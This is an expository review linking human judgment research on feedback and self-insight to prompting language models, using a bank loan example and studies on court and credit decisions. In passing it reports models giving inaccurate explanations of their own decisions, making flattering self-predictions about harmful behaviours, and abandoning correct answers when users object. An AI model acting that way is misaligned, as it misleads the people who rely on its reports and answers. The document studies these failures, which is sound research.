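Newell, Weston and colleagues (2009) investigated why extra feedback usually helps when people work with numbers but often fails or does harm when they work with categories. In three experiments, feedback also helped with categories if it allowed people to infer the direction of each cue. With numbers, people can start by assuming that more of a cue means a higher answer, and the sign of a correlation then confirms or corrects that assumption.

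Castellan's messages were also noisy. A correlation of 0.6, measured over 10 trials, has a standard error of about 0.2, so the same cue could easily be listed at 0.4 in one message and 0.8 in the next. After 200 trials, a correlation calculated from all of them has a standard error below 0.05. Castellan suggested that this variability might explain why feedback on recent trials tended to hold students back. Overload was a less likely explanation, because performance did not steadily decline as students received more information.

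Even a precise correlation with the correct sign can be the wrong way to describe a cue. Castellan cites a study that Hammond reported in 1971, in which the cues had a largely non-linear relation to the right answer. People did not benefit from correlation coefficients describing this relation, but they did better with a graph or a description in words.

The bank's sentence about late payments avoids these faults. It gives the direction and size of the effect in a familiar unit, and the bank can estimate the figure from its full records instead of the last 20 loans. A message such as "late payments have a validity of 0.4" would be closer to Castellan's.

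### How much judges had to gain

Feedback about weights can only correct errors that come from weights. In Karelaia and Hogarth's data from five decades of lens model research, the averages were 0.55 for achievement (r_a), 0.79 for predictability (R_e), 0.81 for matching (G) and 0.80 for consistency (R_s). With the last three averages, the lens model equation gives an achievement of about 0.51 if we ignore its small last term. Perfect weights would raise this to 0.63 and perfect consistency to 0.64, so wrong weights and inconsistency lower achievement by about the same amount.

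However, a few settings with very poor matching pull the average down. The median matching was 0.91 and the median consistency 0.83, which give an achievement of about 0.61. Perfect weights would raise it to 0.67 and perfect consistency to 0.74. A typical judge in these experiments would therefore have gained more from applying the same weights every time than from using better weights.

Matching was worst in complicated tasks. It averaged 0.88 with two or three cues and 0.71 with more than three, while consistency hardly differed. Matching averaged 0.91 when all cues deserved equal weight and 0.80 when each cue mattered more than all the less important ones combined. Karelaia and Hogarth suggest that people approach a task with simple expectations, and equal weights are a reasonable default. The loan task has five cues of unequal importance, so it is the kind of task where human judges had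 the most to learn about the cues' validities.

To compare kinds of feedback, Karelaia and Hogarth looked at experiments that measured performance in the first and last blocks of trials. They multiplied G by R_s to measure the judge's contribution to achievement, leaving out the limit that the task imposes. The table shows the averages. Experiments that combined several kinds of feedback count in more than one row.

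| Feedback | Number of settings | G × R_s at the start | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| Outcome | 92 | 0.53 | 0.17 |
| Weight | 25 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Validity | 19 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

These averages cannot show which feedback works best. People who received no feedback improved more than people who received outcome feedback, which makes sense only if the tasks or the people differed in other ways. The people who received validity feedback also started lowest, so they had the most room to improve.

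Karelaia and Hogarth therefore used regressions that controlled for the starting level, the number of cues, the number of trials, expertise and other features of each setting. Validity feedback was associated with an additional gain of 0.08 to 0.12 in G × R_s. They found no evidence that outcome feedback or weight feedback improved performance. On the loan task, where R_e is 0.8, an additional 0.10 in G × R_s would raise achievement by 0.08, for example from 0.50 to 0.58.

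This evidence supports validity feedback less strongly than the laboratory experiments do. In the regressions that used achievement itself instead of G × R_s, no kind of feedback had a statistically significant effect. The researchers also had only averages for each setting, not data on individual people. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* argues that earlier meta-analyses did not properly correct for flaws in the original experiments, such as measurement error, and may have drawn wrong conclusions about what affects accuracy.

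The figures above come from a 2007 version of the analysis, which covered 259 settings from 78 papers. The version Karelaia and Hogarth published in 2008 covered 249 settings from 86 papers, and information about the task was still the most effective kind of feedback. A preliminary analysis in the 2007 version suggested that this information helps more when the cues are correlated with each other, as income and savings are in most loan applications.

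### Who gained most

Judges who started with a lower G × R_s gained more in all the regressions. Depending on the method, a judge who started 0.2 lower gained about 0.06 to 0.11 more. Chance may explain part of this pattern, because a judge whose score was low by chance in the first block will tend to score higher in the last block even without learning anything.

The people who started badly also did not catch up in every respect. Consistency in the first block correlated at 0.74 with consistency in the last, so much of the difference between judges remained after practice and feedback.

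Experts gained less than novices in some of the regressions, but this doesn't show that their weights were already right. Matching averaged 0.68 for experts and 0.83 for novices, though the experts worked on less predictable tasks and could also draw on facts outside the formulas. After Karelaia and Hogarth allowed for these differences, experts matched the task as well as novices did and were more consistent. An expert may therefore apply wrong weights very reliably.

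Experienced judges can still improve. Wigton, Poses and colleagues (1990), in *Teaching Old Dogs New Tricks*, trained 11 physicians at student health services to predict whether a patient with a sore throat would have a positive throat culture. The physicians received a one-hour lecture, three sessions of computer-based cognitive feedback and monthly reports of the percentage of cultures that were positive. Their predictions for simulated patients improved.

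This study gave 11 physicians three kinds of help at once, so it cannot show which one worked. The monthly percentage alone could have improved the predictions, because a physician who expects too many positive cultures can use it to lower every estimate without getting better at distinguishing between patients. The lecture and the computer sessions could also have taught the physicians which symptoms matter.

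### When feedback lowers performance

Like Castellan's students, other people have failed to benefit from information about their own performance. Kluger and DeNisi (1996) reviewed research on this kind of feedback in *The effects of feedback interventions on performance*. In a later summary, they report that it improves performance on average but lowers it in more than one third of cases. They found no evidence that news of failure and news of success differ in their average effect.

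Kluger and DeNisi's explanation is that feedback becomes less effective as it moves attention away from the task and towards the self. People can attend to the details of a task, to their motivation to do it, or to wider matters that include themselves. Telling a loan officer "Each late payment lowers the chance of repayment by 6 points" keeps her attention on the applications, while telling her "You are the strictest officer in this branch" may make her think about her reputation. Kluger and DeNisi add that the effect also depends on features of the task, which they describe as still poorly understood.

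This theory seems to explain why weight feedback, which is about the judge, failed in the baseball experiment, but not what happened when weight feedback was added to the validities. If attention to the self were the main problem, the addition should have done harm. It made no measurable difference in the experiments of Balzer and colleagues, and it helped in Youmans and Stone's experiment. Castellan's simpler explanation, that weights without validities give people no target, fits all of these results. The theory of attention is more useful for overall verdicts on a person's performance, which contain little information about the task.

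### Four predictions for language models

The human results suggest four predictions about feedback in a language model's prompt. Each depends on an assumption that is reasonable for the people in these experiments but may be false for a model.

1. **Noisy outcomes will improve a model's policy only a little, and they will add nothing once the prompt states the validities.** This follows from Todd and Hammond's experiment, in which right answers brought no gain beyond lens model feedback, and from the absence of an effect of outcomes in Karelaia and Hogarth's regressions. It assumes that the learner is no better than a person at extracting weights from a series of cases. A model that can run a regression on several hundred past loans does not fit this assumption.

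2. **Validity feedback will bring a model's weights closer to the right ones than weight feedback alone, and a combination of the two will work at least as well as validity feedback.** The experiments of Balzer and colleagues support the first part, and Youmans and Stone's result supports the second. The prediction assumes that the learner lacks knowledge of the task and can turn a stated number into a changed weight. A language model's training data include a great deal of text about credit risk, so it may be able to state sensible validities while its ratings follow different weights. In that case, weight feedback could supply the missing fact, and the prediction would fail.

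3. **A summary of a model's own performance will not improve its discrimination, and in a substantial share of cases it will lower its accuracy.** This follows from Castellan's results for the percentage correct and from Kluger and DeNisi's finding that feedback often lowers performance. It assumes that the learner cannot work out from the summary which verdicts were wrong. It does not require a model to have anything like a person's concern for its reputation. Castellan's percentages also gave students no direction in which to change, whereas "you approve 38% of applicants, and the true rate is 70%" clearly calls for more approvals. Such a message may therefore move a model's threshold, but these experiments give no indication of how far.

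4. **Models whose weights are furthest from the right ones will gain most from validity feedback, and models with nearly correct weights will gain little.** This follows from the larger gains of judges who started with a lower G × R_s. It assumes that a poor start reflects missing knowledge, which the feedback can supply. A small model may instead start badly because it applies any set of weights inconsistently, and stating better weights would not necessarily change that. Measuring G and R_s separately before giving the feedback would show which problem a model has.

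## Whether a judge knows its own weights

Feedback such as "Each late payment lowers your rating by 15 points" describes how a judge has been rating. To act on it, the judge has to connect it to its own ratings. Self-insight is researchers' term for knowledge of one's own weights. If a model has good self-insight, the bank could ask it for its weights instead of estimating them from hundreds of ratings.

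### Comparing reported and captured weights

Researchers usually measure a judge's self-insight as the correlation between the weights it reports and the weights estimated from many of its verdicts. To get the reported weights, they ask the judge how much each cue counts, for instance on a scale from −100 to 100.

A low correlation may reflect poor self-insight, but according to *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, it may also arise because the judge is inconsistent or because the researcher measured something other than what the judge meant. In the public dataset that the paper analyses, 1,396 people said how much seven qualities, such as factuality, mattered to them in an AI's answers, and then rated 29,347 answers. People who prioritised a quality did not favour answers that scored higher on a text measure of it, but they did favour answers from models that other participants perceived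 as strong on it. How much self-insight these people seemed to have therefore depended on the measure. For this reason, the bank should ask its model about "late payments in the last five years" rather than "reliability".

Noise also lowers the correlation. The standard correction is

r_observed = r_true × √(reliability of captured weights × reliability of reported weights),

where reliability is the correlation between two measurements of the same weights. With reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.9, a judge with perfect self-insight would score only about 0.85. With enough verdicts, noise in the captured weights is a small problem for language models. *JudgeProfile* (2026) reports reliabilities between 0.91 and 0.99 for the weights of several LLM judges. Weights from different judges correlated at only 0.61 on average, so each judge had a stable policy that differed from the others'.

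A correlation also doesn't measure whether the reported weights are the right size. A judge who reports every weight at half its true size would have a perfect correlation of 1 but be badly wrong about how far to change the weights.

*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) found that the presence of a self-report shifted models' behaviour, even when the report did not mention that behaviour. The bank should therefore collect ratings and self-reports in separate calls.

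### How well people know their weights

The weights people report only partly match their captured weights. *Comparison of Bayesian and regression approaches to the study of information processing* (Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1971) is the usual source for this finding. One explanation, which the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson proposed in 1977, is that people explain their judgments with plausible theories of what should have mattered. Because credit scores matter most to lenders in general, a loan officer may report that they matter most to her, which is accurate only if she judges as other lenders do.

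In a 1989 paper and in *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies* (1992), Reilly and Doherty found that people could recognise their own policy in a set better than they could state it. This is encouraging for weight feedback, which asks judges to recognise a description rather than produce one.

People can also correct a description of their preferences. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) fitted models to people's choices between films or between answers to moral dilemmas, then described in words what each model had inferred about the person. In two experiments with about 450 participants each, participants' edits to these descriptions made the models better at predicting choices not used to fit them.

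Recognition tests also have limits. In *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions*, 32 British family doctors tried to pick out their own policies from descriptions of their own and their colleagues' prescribing. They were no better at identifying the policies they had stated themselves than the ones captured from their decisions. So a doctor who fails to recognise her captured policy may simply have trouble recognising any policy in that format.

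### Language models with random preferences

When a language model describes its weights, it may only be repeating what people commonly say about loans or flats. In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues avoided this problem by giving models preferences that common sense could not predict.

They invented 100 decision-makers, each with one kind of choice. Macbeth, for example, chose between flats that differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. For each decision-maker, they drew five target weights at random between −100 and 100, so Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. The experiment then had four steps:

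1. Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini (trained them further) on 5,000 example choices, 50 for each decision-maker. The examples showed the two options and the preferred one, but never the weights.
2. Each model made 5,000 new pairwise choices, again 50 for each decision-maker and each in a separate conversation. Logistic regressions on these choices gave the captured weights.
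3. In further separate conversations, the model saw two options and reported how heavily it weighted each attribute, without stating a choice. The researchers averaged ten such reports for each decision-maker.
4. They fine-tuned the models again, this time on correct reports for half of the decision-makers, and tested them on the other half. They then swapped the halves and averaged the results.

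| Correlation with the captured weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Target weights | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Reports from the original models, before any fine-tuning | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Reports after fine-tuning on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Reports after further training on correct reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The models had learned most of the preferences and could report them moderately well. The conversation contained no choices from which they could have inferred the weights. If common sense explained the result, the original models' reports would have matched the captured weights about as well, but they hardly matched at all.

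Noise in the captured weights explains only part of the gap between GPT-4o's 0.54 and a perfect score. The captured weights correlated at 0.84 with the targets, so they cannot be very noisy. Even if noise were the only reason that correlation fell short of 1, correcting for it would raise GPT-4o's score to only about 0.64.

A correlation of 0.54 still leaves a lot of uncertainty about any single weight. Weights drawn evenly between −100 and 100 have a standard deviation of about 58 points. If the captured weights were equally spread out, knowing the model's report would reduce the typical error of a guess from 58 points to 49. After training on reports, the error would be about 39 points. The trained models come close to the best human result that Plunkett and colleagues cite, a correlation of about 0.80.

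The training also improved the models' reports of preferences that nobody had instilled. For 100 new decision-makers, the correlation between reported and captured weights rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. This is weaker evidence of self-insight because these weights were not random. A model can get many of them right from common preferences, such as a liking for quiet vacuum cleaners, without any self-insight.

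Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that the models introspected, since training on choices may also have taught them to describe those preferences correctly. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, call this the most carefully controlled positive result in the field, but agree that the reports may draw on stored knowledge rather than on observing the decision as it happens. They examined two other kinds of experiment and found simpler explanations for both. In one, classifiers that saw only the input predicted labels derived from a model's internal states as well as the model itself did.

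This uncertainty matters when the bank corrects a model through its prompt, because the prompt doesn't change the model's stored knowledge. A model that answers from that knowledge may keep reporting its old weight after the correction has worked. The bank would have to capture the weights again to find out whether the correction worked.

### Naming the cue that decided a case

A weight describes many decisions, but people often ask a model to explain just one. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, tested such explanations in eight conditions (four models, each in one version with little or no reasoning and one with more). The models chose between two drugs, two policies or two pieces of software and named the attribute that had mattered most. Each option had four attributes rated low, medium or high, and neither option was better on all four.

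Freedman and Toni fitted a logistic regression to each model's choices on 400 training problems and applied it to 100 new ones. The contribution of an attribute to a decision is

contribution = weight × difference between the two options on that attribute.

The driver of a decision is the attribute that contributes most to the option the formula predicts, which need not be the attribute with the largest weight. Suppose the bank's model compares two applicants, and the first has one more late payment but $40,000 more in savings. The model's weights are −15 points per late payment and 0.5 points per $1,000 of savings, so the late payment contributes −15 points and the savings contribute +20. Savings drive the decision, even though the model underweights them.

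The formula predicted 80.4% of the models' choices on the new problems, compared with 69.2% for a rule that weighted all attributes equally. The attribute the model named matched the driver in only 61.0% of cases.

Part of this mismatch comes from how Freedman and Toni defined the driver. When the formula predicts the wrong option, its driver supports that option, while the model will normally name an attribute that supports its actual choice. If models always do so, the two attributes can match only in the 80.4% of cases where the prediction is right, and they matched in about 76% of those. But guessing would also match more than 25% of the time, even with four attributes, because a model that just names any attribute on which its chosen option is better has at most three to choose from, and often fewer.

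The named attribute differed from the driver most often when two attributes contributed almost equally. Freedman and Toni measured this using the driver of the option the model had chosen. Mismatches occurred in 42.0% of cases in the quarter with the smallest gap between the two largest contributions, and in 11.0% of cases in the quarter with the largest gap. Many mismatches on close decisions are probably harmless, because a small error in the formula's weights can change which attribute comes first. The mismatches in the quarter with the largest gap are harder to explain this way.

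Freedman and Toni tested this more directly by removing attributes from the problem. Across three combinations of model and topic, they collected 314 cases in which the attribute the model named differed from the one that drove its decision.

| Change to the problem | Choice changed when applied to the driver | Choice changed when applied to the named attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the attribute | 59.2% | 36.0% |
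| Set it to medium for both options | 59.6% | 30.6% |

In these cases, the formula identified what affected the choice better than the model's own explanation did. But the models' explanations were not arbitrary. When Freedman and Toni replaced one drug attribute with an irrelevant one, such as the thickness of the label's border, models named the irrelevant attribute in at most 0.3% of cases.

Asking in a different way did not help. In a separate call, each model scored how decisive each attribute was, and the highest-scoring attribute matched the driver in 61.3% of cases. These scores were more stable than the direct answers when the researchers repeated the question or reordered the options, so a stable explanation is not necessarily accurate.

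### Knowledge of AI models in general

Plunkett and colleagues used models from 2024, and larger models might describe themselves more accurately. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) found no sign of this when they tested nine kinds of behaviour in models including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5. For example, they measured how often a model abandons a correct answer in each school or university subject when a user objects, then asked the model to predict these rates.

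A model's predictions about itself correlated with its behaviour at 0.04 when it saw only a description of the situation, and at 0.24 when it saw the exact test questions. Its predictions about "capable AI agents in general" matched its behaviour at least as well, with a correlation of 0.28, and the average of other models' predictions about themselves reached 0.35. The models therefore seemed to know something about how AI models behave, but almost nothing specific to themselves. They also made more flattering predictions about themselves than about AI agents in general when the behaviour was harmful.

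These results do not contradict those of Plunkett and colleagues, who tested whether models could report how much an attribute counts in a certain kind of choice, not how often a behaviour occurs. For the bank, the first is like asking the model how much a late payment matters, and the second is like asking how often it approves students or retirees. A model may be able to answer the first question better than the second. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, likewise describes the evidence that models have privileged access to their own states as mixed.

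A record of past behaviour helped models predict their own behaviour, but they had no advantage in interpreting their own records. When a model was given its measured rates in other situations, its predictions correlated at 0.19 with its behaviour. A separate model, Claude Sonnet 4, reached 0.28 with the same record. If the bank wants to know its model's weights, it should therefore analyse the ratings with a regression or another model rather than rely on the model's own account.

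### Reporting a weight and changing it

These experiments tested whether a judge can report or predict what it does. Changing a weight by a stated amount is a separate ability, and a judge can have either ability without the other. A loan officer may know that she is too harsh on applicants with late payments and still be too harsh on the next one. Another may not know how much late payments count in her decisions, but reliably deduct 6 points for each one once her manager gives her that rule.

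The amount of self-insight that a correction requires depends on its wording:

- **"Deduct 6 points for each late payment"** requires none, because it replaces the old weight.
- **"You deduct 15 points for each late payment and should deduct 6"** supplies the old weight and the new one, but the model still has to recognise where its ratings reflect late payments.
- **"Deduct 9 points less for each late payment"** requires the model to know its present weight. If it wrongly takes that weight to be 10 points, it will aim for a deduction of 1 point instead of 6.

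Plunkett and colleagues changed their models' weights by fine-tuning them on choices, and never asked the models to change a weight themselves. Freedman and Toni changed the problems instead. Blandfort and Pawar found that training models on records of their own behaviour changed that behaviour, but this was a side effect, not a change of a requested size. As a result, a trained model partly described the model it had been before. *JudgeProfile* comes closer to the question of control, noting that a rubric in the prompt can change a judge's overall verdicts but does not directly set its weights. The method that did set them combined the judge's separate verdicts on each attribute using new weights.

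To test the second ability, the bank could capture its model's weights, ask the model to cut the deduction for a late payment from 15 points to 6, and capture the weights again on new applications. The deduction should fall to about 6 points, while the weight of savings should stay at 0.5 points per $1,000. If both fell by 60%, the model would have made all its ratings less extreme without correcting the balance between the cues. Weller and Barkett ran an experiment closer to this one, in which they showed models how the models' weights differed from an organisation's.

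## Telling models how their weights differ from a target policy

Weller and Barkett wanted to know whether a language model that decides on an organisation's behalf weighs the facts as the organisation does, because a model can reach many of the right verdicts with the wrong weights. They tested models against the past decisions of the European Court of Human Rights and a German bank. Their design resembles a 2003 study that compared doctors' prescribing for depression with treatment guidelines, with a language model in place of the doctor and the organisation's past decisions in place of the guidelines.

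### Comparing two lists of weights

Weller and Barkett captured one list of cue weights from the organisation's decisions and one from each model's, then compared the lists by their cosine similarity:

cosine = (β_org · β_model) / (‖β_org‖ × ‖β_model‖).

The numerator multiplies the two weights for each cue and adds up the products. Dividing by the denominator removes the effect of the weights' overall size in each list. The result is 1 if the two lists have the same proportions, about 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if they are exactly opposed.

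In the loan example, suppose one standard deviation is one late payment or $6,000 in savings. Per standard deviation, the weights that fit the world are −6 for late payments and +9 for savings, and the model's weights are −15 and +3. The cosine between the two sets of weights is (90 + 27) / (10.8 × 15.3), or about 0.71.

The cosine measures much the same thing as G in the lens model equation, and neither depends on the overall size of the weights or the position of the threshold.

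A small cosine is weak evidence that two lists of weights are related, because two unrelated lists of 45 weights, the number in the court study, typically have a cosine within about 0.15 of zero.

The comparison also assumes that a captured weight reflects what moves the model, which the tests by Freedman and Toni support.

### Three conditions

Every model judged the cases under three conditions. The last column shows what the imaginary bank might write in each.

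| Condition | What the model received with each case | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | Nothing | |
| Target weights | The organisation's cues, described as strong, moderate or weak indicators | "Savings are a strong indicator. Late payments are a moderate one." |
| Self-correction | How the model's own weights departed from the organisation's across all cases, with an instruction to correct itself | "You rely too much on late payments and too little on savings. Correct for this." |

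Weller and Barkett do not print their prompts, so it is unclear whether the guidance gave the direction of each cue. Being told the direction made a large difference to people in the experiments by Newell, Weston and colleagues.

### The court study

Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the right to a fair trial. Weller and Barkett took 1,000 European Court of Human Rights decisions under this article, half of which found a violation. GPT-5.4-mini coded each case as 45 yes-or-no cues, grouped into families such as delay and access to counsel.

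The regression on the court's own decisions reached an AUC of 0.714. The AUC is the probability that a formula scores a randomly chosen yes case above a randomly chosen no case, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The formula therefore captures only part of how the court decides, and a model that copied it exactly would still often disagree with the court.

| Model | Cosine without guidance | Change when given the court's weights |
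|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.844 | +0.045, not significant |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.842 | No significant gain |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.824 | +0.045, not significant |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.750 | No significant gain |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.710 | No significant gain |
| Minimax M2.7 | 0.592 | +0.176 |
| Mistral Large | 0.083 | No significant gain |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 0.062 | No significant gain |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.057 | +0.682 |
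| GPT-5.4-nano | −0.211 | +0.906 |

Neither price nor general benchmark scores predicted which models started close to the court. GPT-5.4-mini, which had also coded the cues, had the highest cosine, but Grok 4.1 Fast came within 0.002 of it, so coding the cues probably gave GPT-5.4-mini little advantage.

Guidance on the court's weights moved eight of the ten models towards the target. If the guidance had no effect, eight or more would still move that way about 5% of the time. Two of the changes are better evidence, because they are far larger than noise in the weights could plausibly produce. GPT-5.4-nano rose from −0.21 to about 0.70, and Claude Haiku 4.5 from −0.06 to about 0.63. Words such as "strong" and "weak", with no numbers, were evidently enough to give both models most of the court's policy.

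Self-correction moved six of the ten models towards the target, hardly more than chance would produce. Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 0.755, slightly more than it gained from the court's weights. Grok 4.1 Fast lost 0.346 and fell to about 0.50. It was prompted to correct itself even though it had been one of the three models closest to the court and had little to correct.

Across the ten models and three conditions, the cosine correlated at 0.85 with the share of decisions on which the model agreed with the court. The lens model equation predicts such a correlation if the models were about equally consistent.

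### The credit study

The German Credit dataset describes 1,000 loans by 20 cues, such as the loan's length, the applicant's credit history and their time in their current job. It labels 700 loans good and 300 bad. Five models judged all 1,000 loans. Weller and Barkett compared the results on a sample of 300 good and 300 bad loans, where giving the same answer every time is right half the time. A regression on the same cues reached 71.5% accuracy and an AUC of 0.776, so the cues were at least as informative as those in the court study.

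The models did no better than chance. The numbers of good and bad loans in the table follow from the approval rates and accuracies that Weller and Barkett report.

| Model, without guidance | Good loans approved (of 300) | Bad loans approved (of 300) | Approval rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38 | 17 | 9.2% | 53.5% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 24 | 9 | 5.5% | 52.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 109 | 116 | 37.5% | 48.8% |
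| GPT-5.4-mini | 199 | 209 | 68.0% | 48.3% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 134 | 169 | 50.5% | 44.2% |

Three of the five models approved more bad loans than good ones. The models had similar accuracy, but DeepSeek-v3.2 rejected almost every applicant while GPT-5.4-mini approved two in three.

Feedback changed the weights only slightly.

| Cosine with the target | No guidance | Target weights | Self-correction |
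|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.057 | 0.063 | 0.111 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 0.025 | 0.117 | 0.016 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −0.043 | 0.076 | Not measurable |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.033 | 0.207 | −0.082 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | −0.246 | −0.056 | −0.152 |

The target weights moved all five models towards the target, by 0.13 on average. Self-correction moved two of the four measurable models towards the target and the other two away from it. Even the highest value, 0.207, is only slightly larger than what unrelated weights often produce, and accuracy stayed near chance.

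Claude Haiku 4.5 is the clearest example of the contrast between the studies. The same kind of guidance raised its cosine by 0.68 in the court study but by less than 0.01 here.

Weller and Barkett suggest that the difference comes from the norms behind the decisions. The court applies stable, publicly stated standards, whereas the credit data reflect contested social judgments from the past. They propose to test this in other fields, such as clinical guidelines and hiring, because two organisations differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to settle the matter.

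They also report that accuracy followed the weights less reliably in the credit study. The correlation was 0.77, but it fell to 0.36 without GPT-5.4-nano. (Weller and Barkett's abstract on the conference website gives an older figure of 0.15.) This may have nothing to do with norms. The cosines ran only from −0.25 to 0.21, compared with −0.21 to almost 0.9 in the court study, and a correlation is usually weaker when one quantity hardly varies.

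### Errors in the credit data

Errors in the dataset's documentation may also explain the weak results. Weller and Barkett cite the 1994 version of the dataset. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), a corrected version covering the same loans, the older version has severe errors in its coding information. The numbers are sound, but the old key gives the wrong descriptions for many of them.

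The old key mislabels two of the most informative cues. The borrowers it lists as having no checking account had healthy accounts with the bank and rarely defaulted. Those it lists as having a "critical account" in their credit history had repaid all their earlier loans from the bank.

A regression doesn't make such errors, because it learns from the data which code goes with repayment. A language model reads the descriptions, so if it sensibly counts a critical account against the applicant, it will reject some of the safest borrowers in the data.

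Other researchers have noticed the same puzzle without recognising an error. *Improving LLM Group Fairness on Tabular Data via In-Context Learning* (2024) includes a prompt for this dataset that tells the model that applicants with no checking account "surprisingly" tend to be good risks.

If Weller and Barkett's prompts used the old descriptions, their models started with beliefs about credit that were reasonable but wrong for these labels. Guidance that called credit history a strong indicator, without saying which histories were good, could then have strengthened those wrong beliefs. This cannot have happened for every cue, because all five models moved slightly towards the target. But the errors could explain both the cosines near zero and the accuracies near chance. The court study did not have this problem.

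The corrected documentation also changes what the target means. Weller and Barkett treat the labels as the bank's credit decisions. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository, the label records whether the borrower complied with the contract, and every row is a loan that the bank made. The regression therefore captured how the cues related to compliance among accepted borrowers, which judgment research calls their validity, and not the weights that the bank's officers used.

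### From 37.5% to 99.5%

In the self-correction condition of the credit study, Grok 4.1 Fast was told how its policy differed from the target, including that it approved too few applicants compared with a historical base rate of 70%. After this feedback, its approval rate rose from 37.5% to 99.5%, or about 597 of the 600 loans in the balanced sample.

Grok's approval rate rose by 62 points, when 32.5 would have closed the gap. Weller and Barkett call this a degenerate over-correction and leave Grok out of the comparison of weights for this condition, because its three rejections are too few to fit a regression.

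Accuracy did not reveal the collapse. Grok was right in 48.8% of cases before the feedback. Afterwards it rejected only three of 600, so its accuracy must have been between 49.5% and 50.5%. On the full dataset, which has 700 good loans, the same change would have raised its accuracy from roughly 44% to roughly 70%, and a bank that checked only accuracy could have mistaken the collapse for a success. That gain in accuracy is one reason a rate can lead a model to give the same answer every time.

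A measured response would not have helped much either. Before the feedback, Grok approved 36% of the good loans and 39% of the bad ones, so it could not tell them apart. If it had raised its approval rate to exactly 70% without learning to distinguish good loans from bad, about half its verdicts on the balanced sample would still have been wrong.

An approval rate of 70% was also a poor target. The UCI Machine Learning Repository describes the data as a sample in which bad loans are heavily over-represented, so the share of good loans among the bank's real customers was well above 70%. Weller and Barkett measured the result on a balanced sample, in which the share of good loans was 50%.

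The collapse is a single result from one model, Grok, with one prompt wording. The feedback described both Grok's approval rate and how its weights differed from the target policy, so the experiment cannot show which caused the change. Separating them would require giving Grok each kind of feedback on its own, in several wordings.

Such feedback probably does not always have this effect. DeepSeek-v3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 approved far fewer applicants than Grok, so if their personalised feedback also mentioned the base rate, it described a much larger gap, yet Weller and Barkett report no collapse for either model. Self-correction also damaged Grok the most in the court study, where half of the cases were violations and the problem lay in its weights. Grok may react more strongly than the other models to being told that it is wrong.

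### A target that the models did not adopt

The credit data include attributes that anti-discrimination law protects, such as age, sex and whether the borrower is a foreign worker. Weller and Barkett measured the share of weight that each list placed on two cues, one combining sex with marital status and the other foreign-worker status. In the target, these weights were 0.16 and 0.13, about the same as those for housing (0.16) and time in the current job (0.17).

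Without guidance, the models relied less on both protected cues than the target policy did. Describing the target in the prompt did little to bring them closer, and Weller and Barkett think this is part of why the credit guidance failed. Developers train models not to discriminate, and this training may conflict with an instruction to follow a policy that relies on protected cues.

This resistance can explain only a small part of the failure. A model that ignored both protected cues but matched the target perfectly on everything else would have a cosine with the target of about 0.98 if the two figures are components of a vector of length 1, or about 0.84 if they are shares of its squared length. The models were near zero, so most of the disagreement must concern cues that any lender may use. A model that misunderstood all the guidance would also have kept its low weights on the protected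 cues, so the result is weak evidence of a deliberate refusal.

The coding errors make these two weights especially hard to interpret. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey of data used in fairness research, points out that the old key reverses the coding of foreign workers, so fewer than 5% of the borrowers appear to be German. That small group, fewer than 50 people, is actually the foreign workers, and the target's weight depends on them. A model that followed the guidance would have applied the difference to the wrong people. Sex cannot be recovered at all, because single men share a code with women who were not single.

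Even with perfect data, a high cosine can be undesirable. If an organisation's past decisions disadvantaged women, a model that followed them closely would too. Weller and Barkett therefore distinguish two uses of their method. Where the organisation has a legitimate and clearly specified policy, the measured differences can guide a correction. Where the policy is contested, they recommend using the weights to audit how much the model and the organisation each rely on a protected attribute, without asking the model to copy the policy.

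The bank in the loan example would have to make this choice before it writes any feedback. It could fit the target weights without the protected cues, but other cues can carry some of the same information. Job tenure, for instance, partly reflects age, so a regression that leaves out age may shift some of age's weight to tenure. The guidance would then present that weight as a neutral fact about employment. The bank has to decide for itself which weights it is willing to defend, because it can only use its records to find which weights fit past cases.

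Weller and Barkett note that the EU's AI Act classes consumer credit scoring as high-risk. They argue that checks on accuracy and on differences between groups are not enough, because two systems can score the same on both while only one relies on discriminatory weights.

### Models compared with human judges

The target-weights condition resembles validity feedback, which mostly helped people, because the model learned how the cues relate to the answer it should give. In the court study the right answers are the court's decisions, and in the credit study they are labels that record repayment. The court results fit the human pattern, but the gains were larger. The cosines of two models rose by 0.68 and 0.91, whereas validity feedback was associated with an additional gain of 0.08 to 0.12 in human judges' G × R_s. Most people in those experiments already had good weights, so they had much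 less to gain.

The self-correction condition is closer to a combination of validity and weight feedback, because it compared the model's policy with the target. For people, this combination worked at least as well as the validities alone. For these models, it looks less reliable than giving the target weights. Across the two studies, eight of 14 measurable changes were in the right direction, compared with 13 of 15 for the target weights. The five credit models took part in both studies, so these results are not independent, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Grok's two failures are the main reason to take the difference seriously. No condition gave weight feedback alone, so the experiment cannot test the prediction that it would help less than validity feedback.

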